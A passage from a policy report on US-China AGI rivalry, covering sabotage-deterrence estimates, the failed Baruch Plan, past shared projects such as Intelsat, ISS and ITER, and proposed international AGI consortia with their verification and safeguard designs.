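*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. For instance, a president who blamed a runaway AI might ask Beijing for help, while one who blamed Beijing might retaliate.

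None of this shows how likely an attack is. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point to common weaknesses of war games, including small numbers of runs, uncontrolled variables and players who are biased towards action. Real officials can let a crisis drift for months, but people who have set aside an afternoon for a game want something to happen. If China had attacked in exactly 20 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, that would be a decent measure of how such players behave under those rules, but very weak evidence of what the Politburo would do.

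Running more games would not fix this, even though AI players can repeat them easily. League and Dawson used AI players in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and concluded that nobody yet knows where the escalation in such games comes from.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's review for IAPS takes a different approach and breaks MAIM's prediction into three steps, each with its own probability:

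1. China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power (70 per cent).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. If both of these happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The same figures imply how often the other outcomes would occur:

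| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The bottom two rows add up to a 42 per cent chance that China delays the American project by at least six months. In the invented example at the beginning, China had sped up and the merged project was ten months ahead, so a six-month delay would cut its lead to four months. The bottom row describes the most dangerous outcome, because China has done serious damage and the United States carries on anyway.

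Delaney gives reasons for doubting each number. China's establishment may find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic, its institutions may be unable to start such a campaign, and American hawks may treat any compromise as weakness. Changing the numbers by 20 points has these effects on the 25 per cent:

| Number changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment (70%) | 18% | 32% |
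| China causes a six-month delay (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 17% | 34% |
| All three | 8% | 58% |

Someone who shares Delaney's reasoning but is consistently a little more sceptical or more convinced can therefore reach an estimate anywhere from 8 to 58 per cent.

A central project would probably make China more afraid and sabotage easier, but make an American president less willing to back down. If the three numbers became 85, 70 and 40 per cent, their product would be 24 per cent, almost the same as before, but the chance of the most dangerous outcome would rise from 17 to 36 per cent.

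### Why the steps are not independent

Delaney multiplies the probabilities, treating the steps as "largely independent". The multiplication is valid even without independence if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and Delaney defines the steps that way. The risk is that people estimate each 60 per cent without making that assumption. Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the second step depends partly on the third.

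This can change the answer substantially. Suppose China fears disempowerment, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the American government would back down. If China can tell which kind of government it faces, it might cause the delay 80 per cent of the time against one that would back down and 30 per cent of the time against a defiant one. The overall chance of a delay is still 60 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but a larger share of the attacks falls on governments that would back down, so the final result rises from 25 to 34 per cent.

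A war over Taiwan would have the opposite effect. Delaney thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun, and a country already at war is less likely to back down. If China caused the delay 40 per cent of the time against a government that yields and 90 per cent of the time against one that does not, the overall chance of a delay would again be 60 per cent, but the final result would fall to 17 per cent. With both steps fixed at 60 per cent, the final result could be anything from 14 to 42 per cent, depending on how often they occur together.

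The multiplication also omits cases in which the threat of sabotage alone keeps the United States from racing and China does not have to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the second step includes only delays caused by attacks, so the 25 per cent may understate how often the threat succeeds.

### Why other judgements differ

Burdette and Demelash rate the chance of war as low, which does not necessarily conflict with Delaney's more worrying figures, because those are for a different event. Delaney's six-month delay could come entirely from hacking or cut cables. If a quarter of the confrontations in the bottom row led to war, the chance of war would be about 4 per cent, which many people would call low.

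The formal models disagree more sharply. Root's single-round game ends in mutual sabotage, and Root finds that repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes instead that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Such results depend heavily on the values that a modeller gives to winning alone and to shared disaster, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

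Some expert judgements are based on the war games themselves. The Intelligence Rising facilitators became much more worried about a direct military conflict after years of running the game. But if the game's rules encourage last-minute attacks, seeing more of those attacks would make the facilitators more worried without teaching them more about the likelihood of a real conflict.

The risk of attack also depends on timing. CNAS divides the AGI race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. Delaney's estimate mostly concerns attacks before the leader has won. It leaves out attacks by a country that already has AGI, which Burdette and Demelash rate as the greater danger. Rendall and colleagues add that superintelligence might develop slowly after AGI, giving governments time to adapt. A slow transition would lower Delaney's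 first number, because China could hope to catch up before the gap became decisive.

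## Past attempts to bring rivals into a shared project

Players in the war games rarely agreed to build AI jointly, but real governments have sometimes shared an important technology with a rival. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear energy under an international body that would include the Soviet Union. The United States later led or joined shared projects in satellite communications, space flight and fusion research. Of these efforts, only the nuclear proposal failed, and it is the closest parallel to AGI.

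### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its physics expert. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

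*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspection would fail by itself. If every country could mine uranium and run large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The report proposes moving all the dangerous work from national governments to a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. The agency would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the plants that separate uranium and the reactors that make plutonium. Anyone else mining uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason, and the report calls any such activity a "danger signal".

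The Authority would also do all the research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. Its inspectors would be working scientists and engineers, who would understand what they saw. Countries, companies and universities could still make medical isotopes and run small reactors, and eventually run power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which people at the time believed could not be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing of this kind is technically impossible.

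The consultants also planned for the possibility that the Authority would collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain little advantage. The seizure would warn other countries, which could then take over the plants on their own territory and start arming too.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants who had designed it. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he kept most of their design but made one major change by adding penalties. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch gave private industry a larger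 role in mining and refining.

In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block sanctions, including those against itself. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

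Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, all thought Baruch was wrong to insist on abolishing the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it however the Security Council voted, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was crucial, so it was hard for him to compromise.

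### Who would give up what, and when

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The consultants wanted the Authority to begin by surveying and taking control of raw materials, and left most of the later schedule to negotiation. They reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be well placed if the plan broke down. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the know-how only after the whole control system was working. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only if it was assured that no other state could build a bomb.

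The effect is easiest to see by asking where each country would have stood if the plan had collapsed partway:

| Point of collapse | Soviet losses by then | American losses by then |
|---|---|---|
| During the negotiations | Little | Some theoretical information |
| After the survey of raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium and much of its territory | Some knowledge about uranium |
| After the Authority took over mines and plants | Its mines and its bomb programme | Legal ownership of plants still on American soil |

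At each of these points the United States would still have had its bombs, so it could have withdrawn early and lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead.

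The survey could also have shown American bombers where to strike. That was a reasonable fear when some American generals were talking about preventive war.

Another weakness of the schedule was its length. The consultants expected the transition to take years, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Unless the United States gave up its weapons in less time than that, the Soviet Union could reach equality sooner by building a bomb than by joining the plan.

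### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect, then consider how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed without knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

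The Soviet position then softened slightly. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting at the end of July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, though he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned his government that it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection, and Stalin approved. But the inspectors would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

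Holloway describes this exchange in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using documents from Stalin's files. He does not take the exchange as evidence that Stalin thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. Offering a respectable alternative also served Stalin as propaganda, to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly.

At the end of December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union's veto power in the Security Council meant the vote had no practical effect. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Council that the plan was one-sided and aimed at a monopoly, and that Washington was using its continued bomb production to pressure other countries (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). The debate continued into 1948, but neither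 side expected much from it.

### Could better terms have worked?

*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded. The American terms were worse than they needed to be. In June 1946 a State Department official told Acheson that it was unwise to bring up enforcement yet (Doyle, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*). The United States could also have paused bomb production during the talks, or asked for less information at the first stage. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

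Congress made the offer look even less sincere. Two months after Baruch promised to share atomic secrets with an international authority, Congress passed a law that cut off Britain, a wartime partner in the bomb project, from those secrets. A Soviet official could reasonably have doubted that the Senate would ever approve sharing them with the authority.

But there is better evidence that Stalin would have refused any terms. He had begun his crash programme long before Baruch spoke, and he firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb.

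Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. We don't know what Stalin would have done if he had believed otherwise, because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts, Truman refused to disarm without a guarantee against a Soviet bomb. American troops were leaving Europe quickly, and officials in Washington saw the bomb as their main protection against the Soviet army.

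Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. Redrafting the proposal could not have removed one of them, the conflict over inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet secrets and military targets, which Stalin would not have accepted. Zaidi and Dafoe think that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content with second place, or two countries with equal forces. They also admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

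A generous offer can be risky for the country that makes it. Negotiations might have slowed the American programme or revealed how few bombs the United States had. A rejected offer can also become an excuse for force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted the United States to give Moscow an ultimatum: accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

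The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. Votes depended on each member's share of the investment. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with 61 per cent. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one member at 40 per cent of the votes.

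The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, but an American company managed the organisation, and the Soviet vote would have been tiny because the country had little international telephone traffic. It already had its own Molniya satellites, and in 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight other communist countries. Each member had one vote, although the satellites were Soviet.

Intelsat and its Soviet counterpart coexisted without much trouble. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to add satellite links to their emergency hotline, one through Intelsat and the other through the Soviet Molniya system. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat only as the Cold War was ending.

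China joined much earlier, in 1977. Membership gave it international connections it could not yet provide for itself, but it kept working on its own communications satellites and launched one in 1984. It remained a member after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, when its relations with the West were very bad.

Sharing led to a dispute over military technology. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed just after launch. The US government later accused the satellite's American manufacturer of improperly helping China investigate the failure, help that could have improved China's missiles as well as its rockets. Congress responded by tightening export controls on satellites.

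Even allies with a vote in Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, wanted satellites and rockets of their own. When France and West Germany built the Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, the United States would launch them only for experimental use, which protected Intelsat from competition. This restriction was one reason Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane.

### Russia and the space station

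Russia joined the International Space Station project in 1993. The United States hoped to save money and learn from Russia's long experience with space stations. It also feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would go to work for countries such as Iran. In July 1993 Russia promised to follow international limits on missile exports and dropped a plan to give India the technology for a rocket engine. NASA then paid Russia $400 million, mostly for joint work on the existing Russian station, Mir.

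Russia also got a central role in the new station and kept legal control of its own modules. It gave up its plan for a separate successor to Mir, and the core of that successor became Zvezda, one of the shared station's main modules. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of inclusion replacing a rival's own project. But Russia was nearly bankrupt and probably could not have completed a new station alone. Zvezda reached orbit about two years late because the Russian government was short of money.

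The attempt to stop the spread of missile technology was less successful. Some Russian organisations continued to help Iran, so in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia. By 2005 the United States depended too much on the partnership to use it as leverage, and Congress relaxed the restriction because NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft.

Mutual dependence helped the International Space Station partnership survive. The Russian section provided much of the thrust that kept the station in orbit, and the American section supplied much of its electricity, so a sudden split would have endangered every partner's investment. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Russian officials threatened to leave after the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, yet the two space agencies began carrying each other's astronauts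 that autumn, and in 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028. Russia has since returned to planning a station of its own.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India. Under the agreement they signed in 2006, the EU covers about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each, mostly by making parts. All of them get access to the knowledge the project produces.

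No ITER member had to give up its own fusion research. China has built several experimental machines, and private American companies are trying to produce fusion power before ITER does. Russia stayed in ITER after invading Ukraine and delivered a giant ring-shaped magnet to the site in February 2023. The United States withdrew in the late 1990s, mainly over money, and rejoined in 2003, three years before the members signed their agreement.

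ITER has been very slow, partly because its members wanted industrial experience as well as results. Six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, which raised the cost. In 2006 the members hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research is due to start in 2034.

### Why some of these partnerships lasted

The partnerships lasted when each member supplied something the others could not quickly replace. Russia and the United States needed each other to keep the space station running, and ITER's magnets come from several countries. The Soviet Union would have brought Intelsat little except a few customers, so neither side lost much when the Soviets stayed out.

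Countries could also join Intelsat or ITER without giving up their own programmes. China could use Intelsat while building its own satellites, and ITER's members can pursue fusion at home. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to abandon the programme that mattered most to Stalin. Russia gave up its planned space station, but it received money almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to wait years for the United States to disarm.

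Control over a specific part of the project seems to have been more valuable than a vote. A small share of Intelsat's votes would not have let the Soviet Union block anything Comsat wanted. On the International Space Station, Russia owned modules the other partners needed, which gave it influence however they voted.

The size of the prize also affects whether a member stays in a shared project. Suppose that a member's share is worth 3, and that it would lose this share if it tried to seize the whole prize and failed. If the prize is worth 10, breaking away is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 30 per cent. If the prize is worth 4, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. Fusion research and space stations are like the second case, because a country that broke away would gain little that it did not already have.

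None of these three projects promised its owner a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons seemed to, and the attempt to include the Soviet Union failed. That one failure cannot prove that the size of the advantage was the cause, since Stalin and Truman had many other reasons to distrust each other. The Soviet Union also declined to join Intelsat, where it would have gained only a say in running telephone satellites.

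## Proposals for an AGI consortium that includes rivals

The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb programme in return for an American promise to disarm later. Anyone designing an AGI consortium has to offer China a better deal than that. Several researchers have proposed consortia, but most of their proposals would give China much less than an equal say, and some would exclude it.

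### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which includes a draft treaty. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

In MacAskill's proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could buy in later. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes Washington would refuse to include it. He wants China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

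Votes would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later investors could buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. The United States could therefore settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that limiting foreign influence to a few decisions makes the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

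China would have little voting power under these rules. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, the nine founders would still have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds they need. China could affect a major decision only when the founders disagreed.

The plan offers more than most to countries that stay outside. A non-member would be in good standing if it verifiably kept its training runs below a set size and did not attack any member. It would then get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's AI and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes this would give outsiders less reason to steal model weights, neglect safety or threaten war.

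The profits on offer are small, however. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's population, would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the shares, and Russia would get about 0.1 per cent. Access to the AI itself would probably be worth much more to both.

### A single project for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, and cloud-computing companies would have to enforce the ban.

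The United States and China could launch MAGIC together, and any country could join. It would operate from a highly secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. All members would share the benefits, but only carefully chosen researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that letting more countries in makes secrets harder to protect, so they want as many countries as possible to join the ban but only a few to take part in the research.

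The proposals do not discuss whether governments would agree to them. If China and the United States both joined MAGIC, the race between them would end. If China refused, the members would restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China would then be in much the same position as now, but facing a larger coalition.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives China a bigger role but does not propose a joint project. The United States and China would be the first members of a council overseeing a halt to the development of more advanced AI, and each would use its own methods to check that the other was complying. Including a rival in a halt is easier than including it in a joint laboratory, because the rival does not need to learn how to build anything.

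A halt could later lead to a joint project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers making such a project a condition for lifting the restrictions, but warns that any country whose membership was required would gain a lot of leverage. China could prolong the halt by refusing to join. The paper also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single participating country.

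### CERN for AI and Chips for Peace

CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries built together because none of them could afford its machines alone. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different projects. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a laboratory for the European Union and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission. The main aims are to make AI more trustworthy and Europe more competitive, so the laboratory would do little to reassure China.

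Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a project run by the United States with its allies and the leading companies. He thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model than CERN, because frontier AI has obvious military uses. The F-35's foreign partners share the costs and get access according to how much they contribute. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because of the risk of espionage.

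The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a consortium without the United States or China, in which middle powers would pool their computers, data and researchers so they do not have to depend on foreign AI. Such a group would threaten China less than an American project would, but it might add another competitor to the race.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes sharing AI's benefits with other countries rather than building a joint laboratory. The United States and its allies would offer benefits such as cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. In return, the other countries would regulate advanced AI and help keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Any member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips.

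Chips for Peace does not fit well with a central project. O'Keefe says it would probably work best if private companies did most of the development, because governments find it harder to regulate their own projects. The scheme also depends on China needing foreign chips. If China learned to make good ones itself, O'Keefe thinks the scheme would be much weaker unless it admitted China.

| Design | Members | Control of the models | Position of outsiders |
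|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; China could buy in | Mostly the United States | Benefits and assurances if they obey the limits, otherwise no AI trade |
| MAGIC | Any country, perhaps led by the United States and China | The consortium | Chip restrictions |
| European CERN for AI | EU countries and close partners | Member governments | Some open research and licensed technology |
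| Belfield's allied project | The United States and allies | Mostly the United States | Chip restrictions, but some monitoring and information |
| Chips for Peace | Allies at first, then most states willing to follow the rules | Companies and national regulators | Chip restrictions |

### Four degrees of inclusion

An excluded power may fear that it will not know how close the project is to AGI, that it will miss out on the gains, and that the winner will dominate it later. A consortium could offer it a vote, access to knowledge, a guaranteed share of the benefits, or only assurances about how members will behave. Each offer deals with some of these fears better than others:

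| Offer | Ignorance of progress | Missing the gains | Later domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | Mostly removes it | Helps if votes come with shares | Helps if the vote can block misuse |
| Access to knowledge | Removes it | Helps the rival make its own gains | Helps only if the rival can catch up |
| A share of benefits | Leaves it | Removes it while the benefits continue | Leaves it |
| Assurances only | Leave it | Leave it | Help only if the rival believes them |

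A vote is, in theory, the most valuable thing a consortium can offer a rival, but it works only as long as whoever physically controls the computers respects the result. For example, China could vote against using an AI for cyberattacks, and the United States could do so anyway.

A consortium can show rivals how far its project has progressed without sharing how its systems work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work and China threatens war. To avoid war, the United States lets China check that American AI development is moving slowly. It might also give China the previous generation of models or some of the economic gains. China would not have to join anything. But Powell's work on war suggests that accurate information can also be alarming, so China would probably need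 to see that the project was moving slowly as well as how advanced it was.

A share of the benefits is worth more if nobody can take it back. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. Once Chinese companies knew how to make a drug, the consortium could not withdraw that knowledge, but it could end China's access to an AI system on American servers overnight. Beijing's cool response to Nvidia's H20 chip suggests that it would not rely heavily on such access. Barnett and Scher think binding commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible, which would leave only non-binding promises.

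Assurances alone are the easiest offer to make, but the commitment problem also makes them the hardest to believe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends combining them with large benefits, but would still give authoritarian countries little formal power. It argues that after a big enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. If that is right, China would be relying on the goodwill of a world government in which it had almost no say. The more seriously Chinese leaders took this possibility, the less they would value a promise.

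Governments have so far discussed only measures well short of a joint project. The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi produced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which lets the two countries share a little knowledge. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI supports a US-led body for AI governance with China as a member. That body would coordinate safety and standards, and China could join without gaining control over American models.

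### Secret projects and early exits

The obvious objection to including China is that it could accept the benefits while secretly running its own project. The United States could do the same. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a shared project, that membership is worth 3 and winning alone is worth 10. Suppose also that a secret project would succeed unless inspectors found it, and that a member caught cheating would be left with nothing. A member would then gain on average by cheating unless the inspectors had at least a 70 per cent chance of finding the project. If membership were worth only 1, they would need a 90 per cent chance. Generous terms therefore make verification easier, because a lower chance of detection is enough to deter a member with more to lose.

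Inspectors would mainly look for computing power. Belfield describes how they could send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for a forbidden training run, or may not be where its owner says it is. He also estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A project of that size would be hard to hide from the other members.

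A smaller one might be enough. Belfield assumes that computing power will continue to drive progress, and admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a lot or developers could spread training over many sites. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond to better algorithms by lowering the limit on training runs, which would bring more ordinary AI work under the ban and give inspectors many more places to check.

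A member could also break the agreement openly once it was ready. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this with a simple model of two blocs whose chips have built-in limits on what they can do. If one bloc cheats and the other notices, the other can leave the agreement at once, so the cheater may gain very little. But if the cheater has secretly spent months working out how to remove the limits from its own chips, the other bloc would fall behind while it worked out how to do the same.

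Even an honest member could learn enough to leave and compete. China's participation in Galileo probably helped it build BeiDou, and it could learn more from an AGI project. O'Keefe warns against schemes that would let a country leave with the chips or weights it had received. A consortium can prevent this by letting members use its models without holding copies. But this safeguard would make China's benefits depend on servers controlled by others, who could cut off its access.

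Expertise is harder to control, since scientists remember what they have learned. CFG counts this as an advantage of its European laboratory, because researchers would take new techniques back to their home institutions. A consortium with China could limit Chinese scientists to less sensitive work, as MAGIC's selection rules might, but then fewer Chinese experts could tell Beijing whether the project was safe.

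### Slow decisions

Rivals would have little protection without vetoes, but if every member had one, a single government could block a project that all the others wanted. MacAskill would therefore let the United States make most decisions alone, and Belfield expects Washington to consult its allies without being bound by their votes. Both arrangements are faster than consensus, but neither gives China much reason to join.

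One way to reduce the conflict is to require agreement only for the most dangerous steps. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every member had approved it with its own digital key. Disagreement would then delay the run, which would make the project safer as long as nobody was running a secret project in the meantime. Engineers would still need to develop such chips and make them hard to tamper with.

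Forethought's series also suggests restricting fewer kinds of AI. For instance, a joint project could control AI that does AI research but leave countries free to develop systems for forecasting or ethical reasoning, which would give them less reason to resent the limits. It is uncertain whether developers can separate these abilities from the ability to do AI research.

### Expulsion after AGI

For China, the greatest danger would come after the project succeeded. The United States and its allies might need Chinese cooperation while they were building AGI, but they could probably manage without it afterwards. In MacAskill's draft treaty, a two-thirds vote decides whether a non-member is in good standing, and the founders alone would have enough votes to cut off a non-member's benefits.

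The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought thinks people will design better institutions with more time and the help of advanced AI. A temporary treaty may be sensible for the founders, but it would reopen the terms when China's bargaining position was weakest, so China would want at least some rights that no later agreement could remove.

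MacAskill includes safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. If the United States seized the American data centres, the other founders could shut them down and refuse to unlock the weights.

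These safeguards would protect New Zealand better than they would protect China. China could not be a founder, so it would have neither a kill switch nor a piece of the weights. A kill switch would ease China's fear of domination more than a minority vote would, because China could use it without American consent. But the United States would be reluctant to offer China one, partly because China might shut down the project during a crisis over Taiwan.

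The technology may not be good enough either. MacAskill would split the weights only "if technically feasible". Chips need the weights in a usable form to run a model, so a government that took over a working data centre might be able to copy the weights unless special hardware kept them hidden. The government might also disconnect the kill switches before anyone could use them. Split weights and kill switches would make a takeover harder to carry out and easier to notice, which could give other members time to react, but they would not rule it out.

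Another safeguard would be to build the AI to refuse to attack other countries. The draft treaty gives members the power to stop anyone from making the AI loyal to a single country or person. Similarly, Barnett and Scher suggest researching whether developers could signal peaceful intentions by including non-aggression in the document that sets out how a model should behave. Unlike a vote, a built-in refusal would still give a member some protection after it lost its seat.

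Patell and Guest's doubts about reliability and secret data centres apply here too. The refusal would also have to cover non-members and survive attempts to retrain the model. Chinese inspectors could still test the model themselves, which would give them better evidence than a diplomatic promise.

### An allied consortium without China

A consortium that includes China is unlikely, but Belfield thinks one made up only of American allies would provoke China less than a purely American project. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and puts the allied project first for peacefulness and the national one last. The ranking is his own judgement, but he gives specific reasons for it.

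China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an allied project than from a national one. A president in charge of a national project might plan an attack in secret, whereas in an allied project other governments and companies would probably find out. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run was due and what its risks were, and they could pass some of this information on to China. Eventually the partners might let China inspect the project, much as the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces.

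A consortium would be stronger than the United States alone, but the extra computing power would make little difference. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Adding the European Union would therefore increase the American advantage over China only from 5 times to about 5.3 times.

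Control of the chip industry would matter more. The Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential products. If these countries were left out of an American project, they could bargain with Washington and perhaps threaten to sell to China. Membership would give them more reason to help restrict China's supplies. Forethought sees including them as an advantage because a consortium that controlled the whole supply chain would be harder for outsiders to threaten, but China would see that control as a danger.

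Invented figures can show when each effect is larger. Suppose China thinks a national project has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the United States would use such a lead to dominate China. The overall risk of domination is then 25 per cent. If allied help raised the chance of a decisive lead to 70 per cent, China would be safer only if the allies reduced the chance of the United States using that lead to dominate it to below about 36 per cent. If they reduced it only to 40 per cent, the overall risk would rise to 28 per cent.

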